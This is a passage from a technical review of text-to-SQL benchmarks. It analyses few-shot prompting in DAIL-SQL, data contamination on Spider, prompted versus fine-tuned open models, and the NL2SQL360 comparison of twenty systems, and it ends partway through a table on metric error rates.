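Gao and colleagues first compared five zero-shot formats on the development set. EX ranged only from 72.3 to 74.3 for GPT-4, but from 69.5 to 75.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 63.6 to 71.7 for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Small additions to the prompt could matter more than the format. Listing the links between tables raised GPT-4's EX from 74.3 to 76.9 with the simplest format. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's EX from 74.4 to 52.2 with CREATE TABLE statements, but made almost no difference with a format from an OpenAI demonstration.

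The prompt format that scored best zero-shot lost its lead when examples were added. With GPT-4, CREATE TABLE statements tied for last place zero-shot at 72.3, but one well-chosen example raised their score to 80.2, ahead of the simplest format at 79.3. A team that chooses a format using zero-shot tests may therefore pick the wrong one for a few-shot system.

The next experiment varied the number of examples and the way of choosing them. These are GPT-4's EX scores with CREATE TABLE statements, where each example includes its schema:

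| Choice of examples | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.4 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| Similar question | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Similar masked question | 79.1 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Similar masked question and draft query (DAIL-SQL) | 80.2 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| Similar masked question and gold query | 81.0 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

Five random examples add 7.2 points to the zero-shot score of 72.3, and choosing them by DAIL-SQL's method adds another 2.9. Without masking, choosing examples by question similarity hardly helps at three or five shots, presumably because it selects questions on the same subject instead of ones that need the same kind of query. The draft query adds only 0.4 points at five shots, or about four questions out of 1,034. The method in the last row requires the correct answer, so it can't be used in practice, but its score indicates that a better draft could add up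 to two points.

Weaker models gained less from random examples. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.4 with no examples, 73.6 with three random examples, and 77.8 with three chosen by DAIL-SQL's method.

Leaving out the examples' schemas cost GPT-4 nothing, with 82.5 at five shots compared with 82.4. It did hurt text-davinci-003, which dropped from 80.5 to 75.3. The shorter examples left room for more of them, and GPT-4 reached 83.5 with seven and 83.4 with nine. Each of these scores has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, so the experiment can't establish that seven examples are better than five. (The leaderboard version's 83.1 is slightly lower, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote its draft query.)

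Full examples with schemas used several times as many tokens as the short ones, and providers charge by the token. Gao and colleagues estimate that all their GPT-4 experiments on the development set cost $323. A single run of DIN-SQL on the same 1,034 questions would cost about $517, at $0.50 a question.

Self-consistency, for which GPT-4 wrote five queries per question, raised DAIL-SQL's score on the test set from 86.2% to 86.6%, or about nine questions. Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments because it multiplied the cost for so little gain. The headline figure was still 86.6%, but 86.2% is the fairer figure to compare with a system that writes one query per question.

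### Three meanings of "few-shot"

DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL are both few-shot systems, but they need very different amounts of labelled data. The term covers only the first of three quantities:

| System | Examples in a prompt | Labelled examples the system draws on | Examples used to design the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 1,034 development questions |
| DIN-SQL | a fixed set | the same fixed set, a few dozen | 500 training questions and the development set |
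| DAIL-SQL | up to 9 in the experiments | 8,659 | 1,034 development questions |
| RESDSQL | 0 | Spider's training set | no prompt |

DAIL-SQL searches the whole Spider training set, so it uses the same labelled data as a fine-tuned system. Its score therefore does not measure how well GPT-4 would do for a company that has only five labelled examples.

The result for random examples is a better guide to how GPT-4 performs without a large collection of examples. Gao and colleagues drew these from the training set too, but a developer could write five by hand. On this estimate, GPT-4 scores about 79.5 EX with five examples. Having 8,659 to choose from raises the score to 82.4, so the extra 2.9 points depend on a large collection, at least for this model and benchmark.

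Even five random Spider examples share the style of the gold queries, an advantage that a company's own examples might lack. GPT-4's exact match rises sharply with examples, from 22.1 zero-shot to 41.7 with one random example and 71.9 with five chosen by DAIL-SQL's method. EX rises less, from 72.3 to 77.4 and then 82.4. Much of what GPT-4 picks up from the examples must therefore be how Spider's annotators write SQL. Some of the gain in EX may have the same source, since the annotators' conventions for ties and extra columns also affect query results.

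The third quantity is easy to overlook because these examples don't appear in any prompt. Codex's zero-shot prompt was the best of eleven on the development set, and Pourreza and Rafiei also did most of their testing on that set. A new user would not get the same zero-shot or few-shot score on a first attempt, without this kind of tuning, so a paper should report how many labelled questions were used in the design.

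### Contamination

Yu and colleagues published Spider's development set, including its gold queries, years before OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Spider and two related Yale benchmarks attracted over 300 submissions, according to XLANG Lab, so many code repositories probably contain copies of the development set. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it trained the models on those copies.

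The leaderboard's hidden test set gives some protection against memorised answers. If GPT-4 had memorised many of the development answers, it would probably have done worse on the test set, but DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL both did better there. This suggests that memorisation did not have a large effect, though the evidence isn't strong because the test questions might be easier for GPT-4. The test set also became less hidden when Spider's maintainers ran DIN-SQL for Pourreza and Rafiei, because its GPT-4 calls sent the questions to OpenAI's servers. Rajkumar and colleagues had declined to send OpenAI the hidden questions a year earlier.

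A more direct test is to write new questions that no model can have seen. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*. Their dataset, Termite, has 202 questions on ten handmade databases, with about as many tables and columns as Spider's. They distribute it encrypted to keep it out of search engines and training data. To check that it was no harder than Spider, they asked ten people who knew SQL to pick the right query from three options for 20 questions from each dataset. The participants averaged 91% accuracy on Spider and 94% on Termite.

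Ranaldi and colleagues then hid a quarter of the column names in each database and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in. It got 33.4% right on Spider and 13.2% on Termite. On two Spider databases, it got every name right. This suggests that GPT-3.5 had seen at least some of Spider's schemas. Part of the gap may have other causes, because some column names are easier to guess than others. Several of Termite's databases have Italian names, such as *farmacia* and *voli*, and if their columns do too, they would be harder to guess.

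GPT-3.5 also wrote worse queries on Termite, except for the hardest questions. Ranaldi and colleagues repeated the test after removing the links between tables and the sample rows, on the reasoning that a model which remembered a database would miss them less. These are test-suite scores, averaged over databases:

| Difficulty | Spider (%) | Termite (%) | Spider, links and rows removed (%) | Termite, links and rows removed (%) |
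|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 | 91.1 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 | 48.7 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination is mainly responsible for GPT-3.5's better results on Spider, but the numbers are too small to support this so firmly. Scores vary so much between databases that the differences on easy and hard questions are only slightly more than two standard errors, and the difference on medium questions is about one. The 12-point drop on Termite's easy questions is six questions out of 50. It is also odd that the largest drop is on easy questions, since they use only one table and should not depend on links between tables.

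If remembering a schema helped GPT-3.5 write queries, it should have done worse on the Spider databases where it could not guess a single column. The per-database scores in the paper's appendix show no consistent drop. On the six databases where it guessed no columns, GPT-3.5 averaged 79.5% on medium questions and 89.0% on easy ones, compared with 76.9% and 91.5% on the 13 databases where it guessed at least one. GPT-3.5 had probably seen parts of Spider, but how much this raised its score remains unclear. The study also tested only GPT-3.5 in full, although Ranaldi and colleagues mention a small pilot with GPT-4 whose results were in the same direction.

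More recent models have little room left to improve on Spider. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that an agent built on OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview solved 91.2% of Spider but only 17.0% of Spider 2.0. Spider 2.0 is much harder for reasons unrelated to contamination, so the gap between the two scores does not measure contamination.

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) kept the databases and gold queries and changed only the wording of the questions. They had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each development question and ranked these by how far their grammatical structure departed from the original. They then tested six models, including o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 405B, on the originals and the paraphrases. A model that relies on remembered questions should do worse as the paraphrases differ more from the originals.

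On Spider, all six models lost more than 10 points on the most distant paraphrases. On BIRD, which is almost five years newer, their scores hardly changed. Safarzadeh and colleagues summarise the trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of ranks:

τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of ranks, n_c counts the pairs in which the more distant paraphrase has the better result relative to the original questions, and n_d counts those in which it has the worse one. With ten ranks there are 45 pairs, and τ is −1 if accuracy falls at every step. The average over the models was −0.89 on Spider and −0.35 on BIRD. Two other benchmarks, both from 2019, came in between.

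The decline on Spider does not depend entirely on GPT-5's style. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the paraphrases instead, three of the models still lost 6 to 8 points at the greatest distance, though they lost less than with GPT-5's paraphrases. Longer questions do not explain the decline either, because the paraphrases were about equally long at every rank.

The comparison with BIRD is less convincing. GPT-5 was given the gold query while paraphrasing, so it could put information from the answer into the question. In one of the paper's examples, a BIRD question about schools under the "Elementary School District" becomes one about schools "under DOC 52", which names the column and value in the gold query. BIRD's external knowledge supplies the same code, but a paraphrase like this still makes the question easier and could offset a loss from unfamiliar wording. Safarzadeh and colleagues also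 acknowledge that older benchmarks may differ from newer ones in difficulty and style, so the pattern does not prove contamination.

They did not test fine-tuned text-to-SQL systems, which might be just as sensitive to wording. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence from Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 development questions that its creators reworded by hand. GPT-4 with seven examples scored 83.5 on the full development set and 75.8 on the reworded questions. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on Spider dropped from 68.6 to 54.7.

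## The same open model prompted and fine-tuned, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4 reached the top of the Spider leaderboard in 2023 against fine-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters, so the ranking mixed the effect of fine-tuning with that of the base model. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a team can score one base model, fine-tune it, and score it again on the same questions with the same metric. Rajkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-3 curie in 2022. Teams could run this test on many more models once companies such as Meta and Alibaba released large open-weight models.

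Several of these teams saved computation with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it. Apart from a scaling factor, the model then computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B is 4,096 × 64 and A is 64 × 4,096, so training adjusts 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. A lower rank requires less computation but limits how much the model can change.

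### The gain at different model sizes

Gao and colleagues, who built DAIL-SQL, also fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on Spider's 8,659 training examples. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DB-GPT-Hub*, did the same with twelve open models of 6 to 72 billion parameters, using LoRA. These are zero-shot EX scores on Spider's development set. The LLaMA rows come from Gao and colleagues and the others from Zhou and colleagues:

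| Base model | Prompted, EX (%) | Fine-tuned, EX (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16.3 | 66.7 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 25.0 | 67.0 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 42.8 | 69.1 | 26.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 14.9 | 70.2 | 55.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.9 | 74.6 | 21.7 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 56.7 | 77.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 23.5 | 65.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 57.3 | 66.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 60.0 | 71.2 | 11.2 |

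In each family, the smallest model gains the most, because larger models score much higher before fine-tuning but only a little higher after it. Qwen-14B is an exception, but its numbers are unreliable because another table in the same paper gives different scores, 52.4 before fine-tuning and 69.8 after, a gain of 17.4 points.

Training on code can improve a model's text-to-SQL score as much as training on Spider. CodeLlama-34B, which Gao and colleagues tested but did not fine-tune, scored 68.5 zero-shot, almost the same as LLaMA-33B after fine-tuning.

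The largest models may have gained little from fine-tuning partly because they were not trained well. Fine-tuned Qwen-72B scored 71.2, below the 74.4 of T5-3B, a far smaller model from 2021, although T5's input included matching values from the database. Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate, rank and number of passes through the data for every size, and settings that suit a 7-billion-parameter model may not suit one with 72 billion. The large fine-tuned models of 2026 are a better guide to what training can achieve at that size.

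### The gain under different prompts

The gain from fine-tuning also depends on how well the model was prompted beforehand. Gao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with five prompt formats, then fine-tuned it with each. Its scores ranged from 12.3 to 25.5 before fine-tuning and from 62.9 to 69.6 after. The gain was 39.5 points with one format and 51.9 with another. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the gain ranged from 23.8 to 40.8 points.

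In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the same two Llama 2 models scored 0.0 before training. These models answer 12% to 40% of the questions correctly with other prompts, so they should have got at least a few of the 1,034 right. The most likely explanation is that their answers came in a form the scorer could not use. If so, part of the 62.6 points that the 7-billion version gained from training came from learning to answer in the right form, which a better instruction might have achieved without training. Zhou and colleagues also described every schema in sentences. In tests by Gao and colleagues, CodeLlama-34B scored 40.3 with that kind of prompt and 68.5 with CREATE TABLE statements, so the prompted CodeLlama scores in the table are probably too low and the gains too large.

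The prompt still matters after fine-tuning. On BIRD, Zhou and colleagues' Llama 2 7B reached only 16.9% with fine-tuning, and Qwen-72B rose from 19.0% to 20.9%. They conclude that fine-tuning helps more on easier tasks. But in *Open-SQL Framework*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised a 7B Llama 2 from about 2% to 38.0% by fine-tuning it on BIRD. Their prompt included column descriptions, common values and BIRD's external knowledge, while the sample BIRD prompt in *DB-GPT-Hub* has only the names of tables and columns. BIRD questions often can't be answered from names alone, so the small gains in *DB-GPT-Hub* may be due more to the prompt than to the limits of fine-tuning.

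### Adding examples to the prompt

A zero-shot comparison withholds the main tool of a prompted model, which is worked examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore also gave both versions of each model one, three or five examples, chosen by DAIL-SQL's method:

| Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, prompted | 23.5 | 34.0 | 33.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-7B, fine-tuned | 65.2 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 61.4 |
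| Qwen-14B, prompted | 52.4 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-14B, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-72B, prompted | 60.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-72B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 |

(The paper has Llama 2 rows too, but those for the 7- and 13-billion models match, digit for digit, what Gao and colleagues had published for the first LLaMA. They also contradict the paper's own zero-shot table.)

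The fine-tuned version scores higher at every shot count. With one example, it leads by 27.8 points for Qwen-7B, 11.0 for Qwen-14B and 3.5 for Qwen-72B. If the two Qwen-72B scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the 3.5-point lead could be due to chance. The actual standard error may be smaller because both versions answered the same questions.

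The paper's text gives the three leads as 31.0, 24.1 and 3.5 points. This exaggerates how quickly they shrink, because only the first two are differences in exact match. Qwen-72B's lead on exact match is still 13.6 points. As with GPT-4's few-shot examples, much of what the model learned was evidently the annotators' way of writing SQL.

Fine-tuned Qwen-72B's lead over the prompted version falls from 11.2 points to 3.5 when one example is added. The prompted version improves by 5.4 points, and the fine-tuned version gets worse by 2.3. All three fine-tuned models do best with no examples.

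### Why examples can harm a fine-tuned model

Gao and colleagues had reported the same effect in 2023. Their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B dropped from 66.7 to 61.4 when the prompt included one full example, and more examples did not help. LLaMA-13B held steady with one example and lost two points with three.

The losses in *Open-SQL Framework* are much larger. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama, both with 7 billion parameters, in two ways. One version writes the query directly. The other works in steps, first naming the tables and columns, then writing a skeleton of the query with blanks, then the full query. Chen and colleagues chose examples by five different methods, so the few-shot scores on BIRD's development set are ranges:

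| Model | 0 shots, EX (%) | 1 shot, EX (%) | 3 shots, EX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | 2.0 | 5.3–7.0 | 1.4–4.1 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 38.0 | 33.9–36.8 | 29.1–33.0 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned, in steps | 41.0 | 34.1–35.8 | 28.8–31.8 |
| Code Llama, prompted | 14.3 | 18.8–21.9 | 18.5–23.5 |
| Code Llama, fine-tuned | 45.8 | 37.7–40.4 | 32.2–35.9 |
| Code Llama, fine-tuned, in steps | 48.2 | 36.8–38.3 | 31.6–34.5 |

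Both papers suggest that the models had adapted too closely to their training prompts, none of which contained examples. Each training item for such a model consists of one schema, one question and then the query. If a solved question about films comes before the receptionist's question, the prompt no longer resembles anything from the model's fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen-7B again with examples in the training prompts. The model trained without examples fell from 65.3 zero-shot to 61.8 with one example, while the model trained with one example per prompt scored 64.0 zero-shot and 64.8 with one. Both received the same prompts at test time, so the difference must come from training. Matching the training prompts to the test prompts removed most of the loss, but examples still gave no overall benefit, since no combination beat the 65.3 of the model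 trained and tested without them.

A mathematical model by Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, shows how such a loss can arise. They studied a simplified attention layer that predicts a number y from a vector x, where y = θᵀx plus noise, and the examples in the prompt reveal θ. After fine-tuning without examples on one task, θ₀, the layer's prediction works out as

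ŷ = (1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ (θ₀ᵀxᵢ + yᵢ/w),

where the sum covers the n examples and the question itself, whose unknown y counts as 0, and w is a positive constant. With no examples, this is θ₀ᵀx, the best possible answer. With one example, the question's own term counts for only half, and the example contributes the answer to a different question. As n grows, the average tends to zero, and the layer does no better than one that always answers zero. This happens even on the task it was trained for.

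Language models are far more complicated, but Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B on a multiple-choice exam. Fine-tuning on humanities questions with no examples in the prompt raised zero-shot accuracy but lowered accuracy with seven examples. Updating only the value matrices in each attention layer avoided the drop. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) had found that a model fine-tuned on a true-or-false task began giving true-or-false answers to trivia questions very early in training.

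Missing schema columns are another possible cause of the drop in *Open-SQL Framework*. Prompts could have at most 2,048 tokens, so Chen and colleagues removed columns to make room for examples. This affected 8% of questions with no examples, 85% with one and all of them with three. The method is meant to keep the columns that the query needs, but a system can't be sure which those are before writing the query. Still, the prompted Code Llama improved with examples under the same token limit, so missing columns are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

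Comparing every system at the same number of shots therefore favors one side or the other. Fine-tuning appears to add 3.4 points to Qwen-72B's score with five shots and 11.2 with none. With each version at its best number of shots, the fine-tuned model scores 71.2 and the prompted one 65.4, a difference of 5.8. The same calculation gives 11.9 points for Qwen-14B and 31.2 for Qwen-7B. As with Codex's best prompt in 2022, choosing the best setting on the same questions used for scoring makes the scores slightly too high.

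### Small models above 90% on LLMSQL

In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on an easier benchmark of the same name, a cleaned version of WikiSQL. WikiSQL is a 2017 collection of about 80,000 questions, each about a single Wikipedia table. In WikiSQL, 49% of the gold queries returned nothing, mostly because names were capitalized differently in the query and the table.

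| Model | Parameters (billions) | Prompted, 5 shots, EX (%) | Fine-tuned, EX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 22.4 | above 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 53.4 | above 90 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 3.8 | 62.1 | above 90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.3 | 64.3 | above 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 57.0 | below 90 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 21.5 | 71.8 | 78–78.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 685 | 86.6 | not tested |

DeepSeek R1 had the best prompted score, 88.4 with no examples. Four fine-tuned models less than a hundredth of its size beat that score with five examples in the prompt, presumably because their training prompts had examples too.

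OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the highest prompted score of the models that Pihulski and colleagues fine-tuned, but its score after training was the lowest they report. They suggest that larger models may need more specialized or longer training. The training settings offer a simpler explanation. The paper lists LoRA only for gpt-oss-20B, at rank 8, so this model could change much less than the others. All the models used a learning rate of 0.00004, a fifth of what Zhou and colleagues used with LoRA at rank 64. No model's accuracy had started to fall after three passes through the data, so all of them might have improved with more training, perhaps gpt-oss-20B most of all.

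LoRA can't be the only reason, because Mistral 7B and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also stayed below 90% and the paper lists no LoRA for them. Pihulski and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed settings may not have suited every model. Training Gemma 3 4B with gpt-oss-20B's settings, or gpt-oss-20B with a higher rank and learning rate, would help separate the two explanations. Until someone runs one of these tests, the 78% should not count as evidence that large models learn less from fine-tuning.

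The before-and-after comparison isn't exact either. The five-shot prompted scores cover the whole dataset, while the fine-tuned scores cover only the test portion. The scorer also accepted an answer if any of its first ten queries was right, which helps models that write several. Some gold queries are still wrong. For "How many people attended", one counts the matching rows when it should add up the attendance figures. As on Spider, these errors favor fine-tuned models, which can learn to reproduce them.

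### Equal effort, other databases and closed models

Even with the same base model, the effort spent optimizing the prompted and fine-tuned versions can differ. Gao and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and weight decay for the fine-tuned models, and tried five formats for the prompted ones. Zhou and colleagues did little of either. There is no obvious way to compare the effort of a search over learning rates with that of a search over prompts, so a gain is always specific to one training recipe and one prompt.

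The method of fine-tuning can make a large difference. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen3-1.7B from 62.9 zero-shot to 88.7 on Spider's development set. Its training contrasts the correct query with near misses, such as `> 5` for `>= 5`, and checks on generated databases that the two return different results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 8.8 points lower on Spider's test set and 10.3 lower on BIRD. The training took 10.8 hours on one graphics card, but it also relied on 38,000 calls to GPT-4, a much larger model.

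A gain on Spider's questions does not guarantee the same gain elsewhere. With CREATE TABLE prompts, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score by 42.0 points on Spider but by 32.3 on Spider-Realistic, which uses reworded questions. For LLaMA-7B, the gain fell from 50.4 to 40.7. SQLoom lost at most 0.6 points on three altered versions of Spider, so a better training recipe may avoid this problem. Fu and colleagues also trained on Spider and tested on BIRD, where their method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 8.8 points. This shows that their method transfers better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a company with its own databases needs to know how it compares with the model without fine-tuning.

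Comparisons with larger closed models again involve different base models and unequal prompts. Chen and colleagues report that Open-SQL, their fine-tuned Code Llama, beat GPT-4 on BIRD by 48.2% to 46.4%. They took GPT-4's score from the leaderboard, and the difference is about one standard error. On Spider, they list Open-SQL at 84.1%, behind DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL. Their table labels these scores as development-set accuracy, but it gives test-set scores for the other two systems. Both scored below 84% on the development set, so Open-SQL was slightly ahead if its 84.1% is a development-set score.

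SQLoom's 88.7 is 13.4 points above the best zero-shot model that Fu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B. Many of the reasoning and code models in that test ran out of tokens before writing a final query, so their scores are too low. SQLoom leads SuperSQL, a GPT-4 pipeline, by only 1.7 points. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) concludes that few-shot prompting can't replace fine-tuning for harder questions, because fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models scored above 76 on Spider, while DeepSeek V3 scored 51.5 with three examples. But DeepSeek V3 scored about 61 without any examples in Fu and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 had reached 82.4 with five well-chosen examples in 2023. The 51.5 probably reflects the prompt or the scoring more than the limits of prompting.

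## Twenty systems rerun in one test bed, 2024

Authors who copy scores from other papers can easily mix up metrics or data splits, as happened with DIN-SQL and Open-SQL. A test bed avoids this by scoring every system's queries with the same program on the same questions. Li and colleagues built one called NL2SQL360 in 2024 and used it to compare 20 systems on the development sets of Spider and BIRD.

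Thirteen of the systems use what the paper calls large language models, four with prompting and nine with fine-tuning. The other seven are fine-tuned versions of T5, which the paper classes as a smaller pretrained model. These labels describe model families better than sizes, since the "large" CodeS-1B has 1 billion parameters and the biggest T5 has 3 billion. There are fewer than twenty distinct systems, because the count includes six versions of RESDSQL, four sizes of CodeS, and DAIL-SQL both with and without self-consistency.

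Li and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also retrained RESDSQL on BIRD, but without NatSQL because they had no code for that part, and they left DIN-SQL out of the BIRD tests to limit their use of GPT-4. They do not say which other systems they ran and which they scored from published predictions. Their Spider EX scores for DIN-SQL and both versions of DAIL-SQL exactly match those in the 2023 DAIL-SQL paper. GPT-4 seldom gives identical answers twice, so these are probably the original outputs, scored again. The test bed therefore scores all the systems the same way, but their base models, prompts and labelled data still differ.

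### Different winners on EX and EM

These are scores for some of the systems on the two development sets:

| System | Use | Spider EX (%) | Spider EM (%) | EX minus EM | BIRD EX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3, GPT-3.5 | zero-shot | 82.0 | 46.9 | 35.1 | 50.2 |
| DIN-SQL, GPT-4 | prompted | 82.8 | 60.1 | 22.7 | not tested |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | prompted | 83.1 | 70.0 | 13.1 | 54.3 |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4, self-consistency | prompted | 83.6 | 68.7 | 14.9 | 55.9 |
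| CodeS-7B | fine-tuned | 85.4 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 57.0 |
| CodeS-15B | fine-tuned | 84.9 | 78.3 | 6.6 | 58.5 |
| RESDSQL-3B with NatSQL | fine-tuned T5 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 3.6 | not tested |
| RESDSQL-3B | fine-tuned T5 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 3.8 | 43.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned large models do best on EX and fine-tuned smaller models on EM. CodeS-7B has the highest EX and RESDSQL with NatSQL the highest EM, but they differ by only 1.3 points on EX (13 questions) and 1.1 on EM (11 questions), and either difference could be due to chance. The class of model doesn't determine the ranking either, since a 220-million-parameter RESDSQL with NatSQL scored 80.2 EX, ahead of CodeS-1B at 77.9.

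The gap between prompted and fine-tuned systems is much larger on EM than on EX. DAIL-SQL trails RESDSQL with NatSQL by 1.0 point on EX and by 10.5 on EM. Fine-tuning would look far superior on EM alone, but the best prompted system is within two points of the best fine-tuned one on EX.

The gap between EX and EM shrinks as a system sees more of Spider's gold queries. C3 sees none, DIN-SQL sees the same few dozen every time, DAIL-SQL sees a handful chosen to resemble the answer, and the fine-tuned systems trained on thousands. Fine-tuning makes the annotators' exact query more probable, token by token. If they wrote

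```
SELECT age FROM pet ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1
```

for "How old is the oldest pet?", training pushes the model away from the equally good `SELECT MAX(age) FROM pet`. Exact match then penalises the same departure at test time. Execution accuracy does not, since both queries return 12. Self-consistency has the opposite effect. It chooses among queries by their results, and it raised DAIL-SQL's EX by 0.5 points while lowering its EM by 1.3.

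EM depends so much on a query's style that correct queries can score badly. The gold queries that Pourreza and Rafiei revised scored 92.3 on EX but only 81.6 on EM. RESDSQL scored almost as high on EM, at 80.5, although it got many more questions wrong.

On BIRD, where Li and colleagues report only EX, the fine-tuned T5 system RESDSQL-3B scores 14.6 points below CodeS-15B, compared with 3.1 points below on Spider. The absence of NatSQL on BIRD probably explains little of this, since NatSQL added only 2.3 points on Spider.

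Li and colleagues also used a program to search for the best combination of parts from existing systems. It started with ten random combinations, scored them on Spider's development set, and swapped and altered parts of the better ones over 20 generations. The winner, SuperSQL, combines prompting with fine-tuning. It uses a trained component from RESDSQL to remove irrelevant tables and columns, then prompts GPT-4 with examples chosen by DAIL-SQL's method.

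SuperSQL scored 87.0 on Spider's development set, 3.4 points above DAIL-SQL with self-consistency. The search had used those same questions, and on the hidden test set the lead was only 0.4 points. On BIRD's test set, which the search had not used, the lead was 5.25 points, so the combination seems to help on harder databases.

### Results by type of question

An average over 1,034 questions depends on the mix of questions. These are EX scores at Spider's four levels of difficulty:

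| Difficulty | DAIL-SQL (%) | CodeS-7B (%) | RESDSQL-3B with NatSQL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.5 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Medium | 89.2 | 91.0 | 87.9 |
| Hard | 77.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| Extra hard | 60.2 | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| All | 83.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 |

RESDSQL beats DAIL-SQL overall, but a company whose questions are mostly of medium difficulty might see the opposite order.

In the competition domain, which covers subjects such as sport, RESDSQL with NatSQL scored 83.9%, beating DAIL-SQL by 3.3 points. That lead may be only two questions, since the percentages would fit 52 and 50 correct answers out of 62, and a Spider development database has about 52 questions on average.

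Li and colleagues sorted Spider's training and development databases into 33 domains. Fine-tuned systems did better than prompted ones in domains with many training databases, such as colleges, competitions and transport, but worse in domains with few. A fine-tuned system can therefore still benefit from training on similar databases, even though no database appears in both Spider's training and test data. A company with unusual data may get less from fine-tuning than the average suggests. There are only 20 development databases, though, so the results for many domains must come from a single database.

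RESDSQL with NatSQL also has the highest score on questions that need a join. NatSQL leaves joins out, so the receptionist's query becomes roughly

```
SELECT pet.name WHERE owner.town = 'Leith' AND pet.age >= 5
```

and a program adds the join afterwards. DIN-SQL, the best prompted system on these questions, uses NatSQL too. This suggests that the advantage comes from the simplified language more than from fine-tuning. As a group, the large models still do better on joins than the T5 systems, whose average includes the weaker versions of RESDSQL.

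Every system does worst on nested queries, but the large models, especially GPT-4, do better on them than the other systems. Li and colleagues credit GPT-4's stronger reasoning. They suggest the same explanation for BIRD's "challenging" questions, on which DAIL-SQL with self-consistency scored 43.1 and CodeS-15B 42.4. All the scores at that level are consistent with a set of 144 questions, so this lead is a single question. The nested queries are better evidence, because the large models lead on them as a group on both benchmarks.

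Questions that need sorting split the benchmarks. The T5 systems do better on them on Spider, and the large models do better on BIRD.

Li and colleagues also measured how well systems handle reworded questions, using 469 Spider queries that each answer several differently worded questions. For each query that a system got right at least once, they computed the share of wordings the system got right, then averaged these shares. Fine-tuned large models generally scored higher than prompted ones. Graphix, a fine-tuned T5 system, beat every prompted system on this measure despite a lower EX.

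The measure is flawed because it drops queries that a system never gets right. Suppose 100 queries have two wordings each. One system gets both wordings right for 60 queries and neither right for the other 40. It is right 60% of the time but scores 100. Another system gets both wordings right for the same 60 queries and one wording right for each of the other 40. It is right 80% of the time but scores only 80. This flaw could explain part of Graphix's lead.

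The average also leaves out cost, speed and memory use. At June 2024 prices, DIN-SQL cost about 30 cents per Spider question and DAIL-SQL 3 cents, for almost the same EX. The 220-million-parameter version of RESDSQL took about a second per question and used 3.6 gigabytes of graphics memory. For some uses, its speed and low memory use might outweigh the three or four points it loses in accuracy.

### How often the metrics are wrong

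NL2SQL360 runs each query on one database, so some wrong queries pass by luck. Zhong and colleagues had measured this in 2020 with their test suites, on the predictions of 21 systems submitted to Spider. The table shows the share of predictions that exact match wrongly rejected and the share that one-database EX wrongly accepted, treating the test suite's verdict as correct:

| Difficulty | EM wrongly rejects, average (%) | EM, worst system (%) | EX wrongly accepts, average (%) | EX, worst system (%) |
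|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
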